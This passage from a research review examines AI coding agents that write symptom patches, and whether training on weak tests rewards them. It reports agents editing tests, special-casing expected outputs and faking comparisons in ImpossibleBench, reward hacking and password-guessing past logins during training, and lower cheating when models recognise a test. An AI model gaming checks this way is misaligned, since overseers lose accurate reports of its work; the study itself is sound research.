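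Neither may exist yet for a newly discovered vulnerability. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of the patched and vulnerable programs on harmless inputs, though a correct patch sometimes has to change those outputs too. Another option is to attack the patched program. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a fix and a second searches for another way to exploit the same weakness. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the second agent found one in 41% of runs, after the patch had already blocked the original attack. Because the search is limited, the patch may still be exploitable even when the second agent finds nothing.

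Experts still usually settle doubtful cases by analyzing the root cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such review as usually reliable but too laborious for today's backlog of vulnerabilities. Experts also write incomplete fixes. Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the chosen folder, so in 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passes this check because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later. Until then, a benchmark that used their fix as the standard would have accepted the same mistake from an agent.

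## Whether training on test results teaches symptom patching

An agent might add the defensive check to PHP's range() because it never worked out how the function chooses between numbers and characters. Or it might be able to work this out but stop once the crash is gone, because its training rewarded patches that only stopped the crash. In the first case, the agent needs help finding and understanding faults. In the second, it needs a different reward, since better debugging tools would help little if using them didn't increase its reward.

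If agents write symptom patches because they can't find the cause, stronger models should write fewer of them, and telling an agent to fix the root cause should make little difference. If training is responsible, symptom patches should become more common as a model trains on weak tests, and a clear instruction might be enough to get a better patch. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainers' tests fell across three Claude models. This fits the first explanation, but the models also differed in their training.

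### How training reinforces a false pass

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a bug and produces 10 repairs, 30 symptom patches and 60 patches that don't stop the failure. Symptom patches outnumber repairs because they are easier to find, as the error message points to the line where a guard would work. A weak set of tests checks only the reported failure, so 40 attempts pass. A strong set also checks variants, so only the 10 repairs pass. GRPO gives these advantages:

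| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage, weak tests | Total, weak tests | Advantage, strong tests | Total, strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 1.22 | 12.2 | 3.00 | 30 |
| Symptom patch | 30 | 1.22 | 36.7 | −0.33 | −10 |
| Failure | 60 | −0.82 | −49.0 | −0.33 | −20 |

With the weak tests, symptom patches get three times as much total reinforcement as repairs because there are three times as many of them.

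A toy model shows what this could do over several updates. Treat the agent as choosing among the three kinds of attempt, and let each update change the shares as follows, before rescaling them to add up to 100%:

new share = old share × e^(old share × advantage)

The old share appears in the exponent because more common kinds of attempt contribute more examples to each update. The steps are much larger than in real training.

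| Updates | Weak tests: repair | Symptom patch | Failure | Strong tests: repair | Symptom patch | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 23% | 23% | 29% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 83% | 7% | 55% | 19% | 26% |

After four updates with the weak tests, the pass rate rises from 40% to 93%, but the agent repairs the bug no more often than it did at the start. The pass rate alone would make the training look very successful.

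The result depends on the update rule. If the exponent contains only the advantage, repairs and symptom patches grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at one to three. Training on weak tests would then raise repairs from 10% towards 25% of attempts, and symptom patches towards 75%. Neither rule favors repairs over symptom patches. Real training is messier than either rule, partly because a repair and a symptom patch often share useful steps, such as opening the right file.

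An agent can also learn to patch symptoms because it can't find the root cause. If it never finds the real repair, the only attempts that weak tests reward are symptom patches. Strong tests prevent this by failing every attempt, but then the agent learns nothing from the bug. It still needs help finding the defect before it can learn to repair it.

False passes can enter the training even before reinforcement learning starts. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) describes an open recipe in which two stronger models attempt each training issue 3 to 12 times. The researchers discard attempts that fail any test, run too long or contain malformed commands, and they keep only issues that the models solve in some attempts but not others. The agent in training then imitates the remaining 12,567 attempts. None of these filters checks whether a passing patch repaired the defect, so the attempts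 it imitates may include patches that pass the tests without doing so.

The difficulty filter could make this worse. If the stronger models can't repair a bug but can sometimes hide its symptoms, every attempt fails when the tests are strong, and the filter drops the issue. But some attempts pass when the tests are weak, so the issue looks moderately difficult and stays in the training set.

### Cheating and honest mistakes

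Most of the evidence on what training teaches concerns *special-casing*, a cruder kind of false pass in which the code recognises a test's input and returns the answer the test expects. In the calculator that adds instead of subtracting, an agent could return −1 whenever the input is 2 − 3. No programmer would mistake this for a repair, whereas a careful programmer who thought that mixed bounds were an error might write the defensive check in range() in good faith.

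Special-casing the tests and writing a shallow fix can earn the same test reward, but they call for different precautions. Hiding the tests makes special-casing much harder because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen. It doesn't stop the agent from writing a shallow fix, which requires only the bug report. Telling the agent not to cheat won't do much either if it thinks its shallow fix is the right one.

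*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates deliberate cheating by using tests that no honest solution can pass. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task. In one problem, the program must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test passes only if the program returns 3.

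The researchers made two versions of each task. In the *one-off* version, a single expected value is wrong. The *conflicting* version includes both the wrong test and the right one, so no consistent program can pass both. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that either the maintainers' fix or the unchanged program could pass.

The agent can read the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests it failed. Its instructions forbid editing the tests and tell it to stop and report any that contradict the task, so every pass counts as cheating.

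GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods agents used to pass into four groups. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others changed how the program compares values so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls so that the code could return a different result for the same input the second time. The fourth method was special-casing. OpenAI's models used it most of the time on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open Chinese model, mostly edited the tests.

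More capable models generally had higher cheating rates. This may be partly because cheating takes skill, and a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. But the newer Claude models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on some models. These are the cheating rates on conflicting tasks before and after each change:

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
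|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | – |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| An option to stop and call for a human, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was contradictory. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated at rates above 85% without the words about passing, so that wording doesn't explain the cheating. Telling the agent to stop if a test was wrong did reduce it.

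A new instruction doesn't make a model better at programming, so the drop from 92% to 1% must come from what GPT-5 was inclined to do, and inability is a poor explanation for this kind of false pass. The benchmark can't show that training created the inclination, because the researchers tested only finished models. Instructions might also have quite a different effect on honest but shallow fixes for ordinary bugs.

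Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting them read the tests without changing them restored their scores on the ordinary versions and stopped the test editing, but not the special-casing. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

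### Where cheating rates stand in 2026

Anthropic uses impossible coding problems of its own. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model cheated less and responded more to the instruction, but it still cheated on one problem in five after being told not to. The problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the two sets of rates don't form a single trend.

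Tests from late 2026 cover more than code. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios that offer a way to score well without doing the task properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took such a shortcut in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. A model can avoid shortcuts like this and still write shallow patches.

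Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the few environments where it cheated often, telling it in one added line that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

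peralice calls the results tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work. On a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap but had a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did tailor its code to the evaluation data. That is closer to how a false pass would arise in training, where nobody sets the trap on purpose.

### What Anthropic sees during training

The reinforcement mechanism depends on how often cheating earns a reward in training, which rates on finished models don't show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports this frequency directly. Another Claude model reads samples of the training attempts and flags those in which the model being trained tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. It then judges whether each flagged attempt was rewarded.

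On a large family of coding tasks, the new model cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of its attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for Anthropic's earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. The models tried to cheat far more often. On the tasks shared by the newest models, the grader flagged 20% to 28% of each model's attempts, and the new model had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether such behaviour is bad often depends on the context.

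This measure leaves out symptom patches. It also leaves out special-casing based on tests that the agent was allowed to read, because those tests are part of the task. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. If the tests used in training have similar gaps, training rewards ordinary mistakes far more often than the cheating that Anthropic counts.

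Anthropic also tracks how often the model mentions a grader when the task description hasn't. In the longer coding tasks, it did so in most attempts at the start of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did little to increase the rate, which stayed fairly constant throughout. Anthropic believes that most of these mentions don't lead to exploitation, though a model that is thinking about its score might be more likely to write a patch that merely passes.

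### Training on flawed tests

Anthropic has also deliberately trained models on exploitable tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They taught it some ways to exploit graders, through specially written documents or in its instructions. When they then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, it learned to use the exploits.

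This is good evidence for one part of the mechanism, that rewarding an exploit can lead a model to use what it previously only knew about. The experiment can't show how often a model would discover the exploits unaided, because the researchers supplied them. The exploits were also ways of fooling the grader, so the results don't show whether the model wrote shallow repairs more often.

A follow-up from August 2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a larger model and many training tasks with exploitable flaws. This model also learned to exploit its graders. Anthropic presents the experiment as a plausible example of a real training run without the company's usual work to prevent and detect such behaviour.

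Flawed tasks also got into the training of Fable 5.1 by accident. In a small fraction of the tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, it met a login page but had no password. Guessing one was rewarded, and so were more drastic ways around the login. <br>

Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks without the flaw, and every model tried to guess a password every time. The company concludes that the habit had spread beyond the flawed tasks. But because earlier models also guessed every time, the test can't show how much the flawed tasks in this run added to the habit.

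Anthropic's audit found that about half of its computer-use tasks either rewarded exploits or made them possible. The company removed these tasks from future runs until it could improve them, and added tasks that discourage exploits. It had missed the flaws partly because it had checked the tasks with older models that couldn't find them. Similarly, a software test suite that catches every symptom patch from today's agents may have gaps that a stronger agent finds during training.

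### Comparing weak and strong tests

These experiments show that models learn to exploit a flawed grader, which makes it plausible that they learn to write symptom patches too. To test that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on weak tests and another on strong tests, then count the symptom patches each copy writes. None of the training experiments described so far does this.

Two studies come close to testing whether training on test results teaches symptom patching. Both Liu, Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared training on original tests with training on strengthened ones, but they measured only how many new issues the model resolved. They did not sort the passing patches into repairs and symptom patches. The run in which Mohsin and colleagues rewarded only correctness has the same limitation, and they did no matching run with weaker tests.

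A direct experiment would use bugs that each have a weak and a strong set of tests. The weak set would contain the reported failure and the project's older tests, and the strong set would add variants of the failure and the developer's tests. The starting model should already repair each bug occasionally, because otherwise every attempt would fail the strong tests and the model would learn nothing from them. Researchers would train several copies of the model on each set for the same number of updates, and keep one copy without reinforcement learning for comparison.

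All the copies would then work on new bugs, with the tests hidden from them. Reviewers who don't know which copy wrote a patch would sort the patches into repairs, symptom patches, special-casing and failures. They should report symptom patches both as a share of all attempts and as a share of attempts that pass the weak tests. In the second version of the toy model, training raises the share of all attempts but leaves the share of passing attempts at 75%, so reporting only one share could mislead readers.

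If 5% of one group's passing patches hide the defect and 10% of the other's do, the researchers would need about 430 patches from each group, all for different bugs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Results also vary between training runs, so they would need more than one run per group.

The same experiment could help show whether models patch symptoms out of habit or because they can't repair the underlying defect. In half of the attempts, the instructions would ask for a repair of the underlying defect and warn that hidden tests cover other inputs. If the copies trained on weak tests then repair as many bugs as those trained on strong tests, they already had the ability but weren't using it. If they still write symptom patches, a more forceful instruction probably won't help, and the next step would be to tell them where the defect is.

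## Whether knowing the place or the cause improves repairs

On the localization view, an agent fails to repair a bug because it doesn't know where the fault is, so a list of the faulty functions should let it repair many more bugs. On the diagnosis view, it fails because it doesn't know the cause, so the list should help little and an explanation of the failure should help more. Researchers can test this without training a model, by adding the list or the explanation to the bug report and counting how many more bugs the agent resolves. The gain from the list also suggests how much a location reward could achieve, because an agent that learned to locate faults perfectly would have the same information as the list.

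### Lists of suspicious places

In *From Finding to Fixing* (October 2026), three researchers at the University of Alberta gave mini-SWE-agent the lists produced by six localization tools. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca worked from the text of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL worked from the failing tests for 854 Java bugs in Defects4J. The agent ran with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, both with each tool's list in its instructions and without any list. This produced 18 comparisons and 16,248 trajectories.

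Adding a list changed the share of bugs resolved by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 changes were negative. This doesn't prove that the lists do harm, because no single change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 18 comparisons. Each run without a list was also the baseline for three tools, so one lucky run would make all three look bad. But a large benefit would very likely have shown up in these results.

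The agent had little to gain from a list because it usually found the right file without one. Depending on the model and benchmark, in 88.6% to 99.4% of attempts without a list it opened a file that the maintainers had changed, compared with 87.1% to 99.6% of attempts with one. The researchers read 40 trajectories in which the agent had no list. In 30 of them, it searched for a name that appeared in the bug report or the failing test. In seven it followed an explicit clue straight to a file, and in three it guessed the name of the class from the name of the test. A list mostly helped the agent reach the right file sooner, by up to two steps on average.

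Accurate lists didn't reliably help either. When the first place on the list was right, the success rate changed by between −2.6 and +1.7 points. Wrong lists could lower the success rate, which fell from 60.4% to 48.1% on the 106 issues where OrcaLoca gave GPT-5.6 Luna no correct location. The tools are also more accurate on bugs that are easier to repair without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, working without a list, repaired 79.2% of the Java bugs for which AutoFL's first guess was right, but 63.0% of those that AutoFL missed.

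The lists did reduce the agent's own token use in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 31%. But the localization tools use tokens too, and when those are included, the total rose in 13 comparisons and more than doubled in two.

Mohsin and colleagues got a similar result with an older model. Their agent resolved 210 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified when it listed likely places at the start and made one attempt at each, about the same as the 213 it resolved with blind retries. It resolved 225 when it abandoned a place only after running the code had shown that an attempt there was wrong, a small advantage over the 221 it resolved with independent retries.

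### Perfect hints

Since a tool's list may be wrong, the Alberta researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Luna hints taken from the reference patches. The location hints listed either the files the maintainers had changed or the exact functions and other named parts of the code. To write the hints about the cause, a language model read the issue, the faulty code and the reference patch, then explained why the program fails. The researchers told it not to name a place to repair or describe the fix.

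They tried the hints on four sets of issues. In one, a language model had rewritten the SWE-bench Verified issues to remove direct clues to the location. SWE-bench Multimodal contains issues with images, and the last set consists of the 221 bugs in SWE-bench Pro:

| Hint | Verified | Verified, clues removed | Multimodal | Pro bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| Right files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
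| Right functions | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Functions and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

On the original Verified issues, giving the agent the exact functions added 2.8 points, giving it the cause added 4.4, and giving it both added 6.6. With the location clues removed from the issues, giving it both added 13.0. So knowing the location helps more when the bug report doesn't already reveal it, and an agent that knows the cause can still benefit from knowing the location.

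The evidence that knowing the cause helps more than knowing the place is weaker. On the original issues, the gap was 1.6 points, or eight issues, and each setting ran only once. When the same model ran with and without LocAgent's list, 39 issues changed outcome, 16 for the better and 23 for the worse. If about 40 outcomes flip at random between two runs, a net difference of six in either direction would be normal. The eight-issue gap could therefore be chance, though the 33-issue gain from both hints almost certainly is not. Knowing the cause also helped more on the rewritten issues, by 12, and on the Multimodal issues, by 23, which makes the ordering more believable.

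SWE-bench Pro doesn't fit this pattern. Giving the agent the cause added 2.7 points (six bugs), giving it the functions added 3.6 points (eight bugs), and giving it both did no better than the cause alone. Repairs in this benchmark are more spread out, with 83% of the reference patches changing several files, compared with 14% in Verified. An agent that knows why the program fails may still have to find many of the necessary edits. Some of the benchmark's tests are also flawed, and hints can't help much if the tests reject a correct patch.

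The cause hints may also reveal more than they were meant to. For the calculator that adds when it should subtract, a fair description of the cause would be that subtraction adds its operands. This names no line and proposes no edit, but it leaves the agent very little to work out. The rewritten issues have a similar problem, because the model that rewrote them had seen the reference patches. With both hints, the agent resolved seven more of the rewritten issues than of the originals. This may be chance, or the rewriting may have made some issues clearer.

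### Building a diagnosis from test runs

FORECAST, a program that Smytzek and colleagues presented in November 2026, produces a diagnosis without a language model and without seeing the reference patch. It needs at least one test that fails because of the bug. Their calculator has nine tests. The two that fail are 2 − 3 and 2 × (1 − 1), and those that pass include (1 + 2) × 3 and 1 − 0. FORECAST then works as follows:

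1. It runs the failing tests and the passing tests that share code with them. It records which functions run, which conditions hold, how values compare, and where the program sets and uses each variable.
2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls. The code that parses a whole expression and the same code parsing a part in brackets appear at different points in the tree, so FORECAST doesn't mix them up.
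3. At each point that both passing and failing runs reach, it looks for the observation that best separates them. It also notes any call that only failing runs make.
4. If no single observation separates the runs perfectly, it tries pairs joined by "and" or "or".
5. It removes weak and redundant observations, keeps at most ten, puts them in the order in which they happened, and adds this *cause chain* to the issue.

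The score in step 3 is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

score = (tp × tn − fp × fn) ÷ √((tp + fp) × (tp + fn) × (tn + fp) × (tn + fn))

Here *tp* and *fn* count the failing cases with and without the observation, and *fp* and *tn* count the passing cases with and without it. A score of 1 means the observation holds in every failing case and in no passing one. In the calculator, the multiplication code calls the subtraction code in one of the two failing tests and in none of the seven passing ones. The score is 7 ÷ √(1 × 2 × 7 × 8), or 0.66. FORECAST normally drops anything below 0.6, which reduces 19 observations to four:

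| Step | What happens in the failing run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the brackets, the parser finds an operator that isn't a plus sign | 0.61 |
| 2 | The parser returns a subtraction for that part | 0.61 |
| 3 | The multiplication code calls the subtraction code | 0.66 |
| 4 | The multiplication code reads a plain number as its left operand | 1.00 |

The first three steps lead to the subtraction code, which contains the defect. The fourth has the highest score but is unrelated to the bug. It appears because 2 × (1 − 1) has a plain number on the left, while the passing test (1 + 2) × 3 has a sum there. One more passing test, such as 2 × (1 + 1), would have lowered its score. The chain also doesn't include the faulty line, because evaluating 1 − 0 runs that line too and still gives the right answer.

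The example shows why a cause chain doesn't prove causation, as Smytzek and colleagues acknowledge. FORECAST finds differences between runs but, unlike delta debugging, doesn't test them by experiment, so an agent still has to decide which ones matter.

### What the cause chains added

Smytzek and colleagues gave the chains to five agents on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Each agent ran with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, both with extended reasoning turned off:

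| Agent | Haiku 4.5, no chain | Haiku 4.5, chain | Qwen3.5, no chain | Qwen3.5, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| All five | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

Every agent improved significantly with both models, and repeated runs gave similar totals. AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent can run the official tests while they work, so their success rates aren't comparable with the other agents'. But they could run those tests both with and without a chain, and RepairAgent still gained the most.

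To find out which part of the chain helps, the researchers replaced it with other information. These are the numbers of issues resolved out of 300 with Qwen3.5, with the first two rows averaged over three runs:

| Information added to the issue | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| Cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| Chain from a different bug in the same project | 119 | 54 |
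| Same observations in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the places that the chain names | 125 | 66 |
| Ranking of suspicious methods | 126 | – |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| Cause chain and test output | 234 | – |

A chain from a different bug made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from a longer prompt or something that looks like a diagnosis. With only the places, the agents kept about a tenth of the gain. Shuffling the observations removed about 60% of the gain, which suggests the agents use the chain as an account of how the run unfolded, not just as a set of clues.

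The chains also helped when they pointed to the wrong files. On 134 of the 300 issues, the chain named none of the files that the maintainers had changed. With Haiku 4.5, the five agents still gained 20.7 points on these issues, compared with 23.7 on the rest. Smytzek and colleagues conclude that the agents benefit from learning what code the failing test runs and how its values differ from those in passing runs.

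Producing a chain took a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue, which is slow for a single repair, but several attempts can share a chain. The tokens used per resolved issue also fell by 60% with Haiku 4.5 and 50% with Qwen3.5.

### How far the two studies agree

Knowing the location produced similar gains across the studies. The exact functions added 2.8 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, while the places from the chain and the ranking of methods added 2.3 and 2.7 points for mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5. The results for a diagnosis seem to conflict, with a gain of 4.4 points in one study and up to 45 in the other.

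Much of this disagreement comes from the different starting points. GPT-5.6 Luna already resolved 73.4% of its issues, so it had fewer left to gain. A fairer comparison uses only mini-SWE-agent, which both studies tested, and divides each gain by the share of issues that the agent had failed to resolve:

| Model and hint | Gain in points | Gain as a share of unresolved issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, right functions | 2.8 | 11% |
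| GPT-5.6 Luna, cause | 4.4 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, functions and cause | 6.6 | 25% |
| Haiku 4.5, cause chain | 11.0 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5, cause chain | 25.0 | 42% |

A cause chain includes file names and line numbers, so it is most comparable to the hint that gives both the functions and the cause. By this measure, that hint and the chain for Haiku 4.5 did equally well. The benchmarks differ, so the exact tie is partly luck, but the studies' results are much closer than they appear from the headline figures. The weakest model gained the most, and nobody has run either test with a current frontier model.

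Both studies gave the agent information it would normally lack. The Alberta researchers took their causes from the maintainers' fix. FORECAST took its chains from the maintainers' tests, which also determined whether the agent had succeeded. A chain can therefore reveal what the grader will check as well as what went wrong. The test output alone produced 40% of the gain, although RepairAgent's large improvement shows that access to the tests can't be the whole explanation. When Guo and colleagues had SWE-Doctor build its diagnosis from tests it wrote itself, it beat mini-SWE-agent by only two points on SWE-bench Verified.

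Both studies also count patches that pass the tests, without establishing whether they repair the cause. Smytzek and colleagues did compare 100 passing patches, 50 from each of two agents, with the maintainers' fixes. They judged 88 to be correct and 12 to miss part of what the maintainers intended. The agents had also resolved 56 of these bugs without a chain, and for those bugs 48 patches were correct with the chain and 47 without it. The chains helped the agents resolve more bugs, but this small sample gives no sign that they made a passing patch more likely to be correct. One researcher made all the judgements and knew which patches came from which condition.

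Some failures may come more from an agent's approach than from missing information. Mohsin and colleagues ran each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified under eight different instructions on how to solve it. At least one of the eight led to a passing patch for 305 issues, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts. No single instruction resolved as many as 305. A user couldn't simply collect all 305 fixes, because picking the successful attempt requires the official tests. But the agent could evidently repair many bugs that it missed under any one instruction, without knowing their place or cause in advance.

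### Root causes of crashes

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* comes closer to measuring whether patches repair the cause. It describes Kumushi, an agent that looks for the origin of a crash before it edits anything. A fuzzer spends up to 12 hours altering the original crash input and keeps the variants that still cause a crash. Kumushi lists the functions that run on each variant, then adds functions from the crash report and from an analysis of the code.

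It ranks the functions by combining different kinds of evidence:

score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Each *s* is the strength of one kind of evidence. Suppose a function was active when the program crashed (0.85) and had also allocated and freed the memory involved (0.95). Its score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925, which is higher than that of a function with only one kind of evidence. The agent receives the code of the 20 highest-ranked functions, along with guidelines for writing a good fix.

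The researchers compared Kumushi with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++, using GPT-5.2 for both. About the same share of each agent's patches passed the automated checks, which included 12 hours of fuzzing per patch (85.4% for Kumushi and 86.0% for Codex). Reviewers with experience in security research then judged the passing patches without knowing which agent had written them. They rated 84.9% of Kumushi's patches and 77.8% of Codex's as root-cause fixes, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 144 bugs that both agents had patched successfully, the reviewers called 37 ties and preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

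This supports the idea that better information leads to better patches, but it can't show which information mattered, because Codex received neither the ranked functions nor the guidelines. Kumushi also cost about $4 per bug, while Codex cost less than $1. When two fixes both addressed the root cause, the reviewers preferred the more precise one, so their preferences partly reflect precision, not just whether the defect was gone.

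One of the bugs, in the audio library libsndfile, shows that an agent can find the cause and still patch the symptom. The library reads compressed sound in blocks. Each block starts with a header of 4 bytes per channel, and the rest must divide evenly into groups the same size as the header. A stereo file that declares 20-byte blocks breaks this rule, because 12 bytes remain after the header and each group takes 8. As a result, the program reads past the end of the data. Codex worked out the rule and read more of the code, but then only guarded the individual writes where the crash occurred. Kumushi made the library reject such files when it opens them.

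For another bug, Kumushi's list led it to the wrong place. The compiler for mruby, a compact version of Ruby, replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had already set the destination of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the program crashed much later. Kumushi's analysis couldn't trace the crash back to the compiler, so Kumushi added a check at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed they were one byte out of place, and fixed the compiler.

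Knowing which change introduced a bug isn't always enough either. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave repair systems the commit that introduced each of 19 vulnerabilities in Java projects. Claude Code repaired the most, 16, and the best specialised system repaired 13.

### An experiment to separate place from cause

A decisive test could use recent bugs and hidden variants of each failure, like the audit proposed for SWE-bench patches. Programmers would diagnose each bug without seeing the maintainers' fix or tests, confirm the diagnosis by experiment, and write down the place and the cause separately. The same agent would then try to fix each bug under six conditions: with no hint, the place, the cause, both, an explanation of a different bug, or a diagnosis that another copy of the agent had produced from the issue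 alone. Reviewers who don't know which hint the agent received would judge whether the defect is gone.

The number of bugs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If about 8% of outcomes differ between two conditions, as they did with LocAgent's list, around 390 bugs would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap between place and cause. Detecting a 1.6-point gap, like the one on SWE-bench Verified, would take about 2,450. The experiment should also be repeated with models of different strengths, since existing results suggest that weaker models gain more.

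If knowing the place helps as much as knowing the cause, a location reward is more practical, because a program can calculate it from a patch. If the programmers' diagnoses help but the agent's own do not, training should concentrate on producing better diagnoses. If the hints raise the number of passing patches without raising the share that repair the defect, agents probably need a stricter reward more than better information.

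## Whether graders can recognise a root-cause fix

A stricter reward needs a way to distinguish a root-cause fix from a symptom patch. Tests can do this for the inputs someone thought to test. Beyond those inputs, methods that reward diagnosis rely on a language model to read the patch, the agent's steps or its explanation. Such a grader is useful only if it can distinguish a correct diagnosis from a persuasive but wrong one. Researchers have mostly tested graders on easier questions, such as whether a patch resembles the maintainers' fix or passes the tests.

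### Comparing a patch with the maintainers' fix

In their study of Linux kernel crashes, Huang and colleagues had thousands of patches to compare with the maintainers' fixes. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the agent's patch, the maintainers' fix and the message that came with that fix. It votes nine times on whether the two patches are equivalent, and the majority decides. To validate it, the researchers obtained comparisons that people had made by hand for an earlier project, covering 79 kernel bugs:

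| | Grader: equivalent | Grader: different |
|---|---|---|
| People: equivalent | 20 | 5 |
| People: different | 3 | 51 |

The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with people on 71 of the 79 patches (90%). A grader that always answered "different" would have agreed on 54 (68%), so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The 90% is also slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues picked Gemini 3 Flash for doing best of four models on these same patches. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with people on two fewer.

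Even perfect agreement would not show that the grader can recognise a root-cause fix, because the grader only compares patches with the maintainers' fix. Suppose the date program's maintainers swap the day and month back at the end of the parser, while an agent makes the parser read them in the right order. The grader would mark the agent's patch as different, even though it is right for every date.

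If used as a reward, the same grader would discourage any repair the maintainers didn't think of and favour agents that remember the published fix. Gemini 3 Pro's patches were equivalent to the maintainers' for 16.7% of bugs fixed before its training cutoff and 13.6% of bugs fixed after it. A reference patch that contains a mistake can also mislead a grader, as happened with one of the Linux fixes in 1Password's study.

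### Writing the criteria from the code

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, do without the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes about twenty criteria for the issue, without access to the maintainers' fix or the official tests. The criteria cover where the change belongs, what the issue asks for, shortcuts such as weakening a test, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the criteria and the finished patch, and decides which criteria the patch meets:

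score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The researchers had two models make 16 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified and used several methods to choose one of the 16 patches:

| Method of choosing | Resolved, Qwen3-32B | Resolved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
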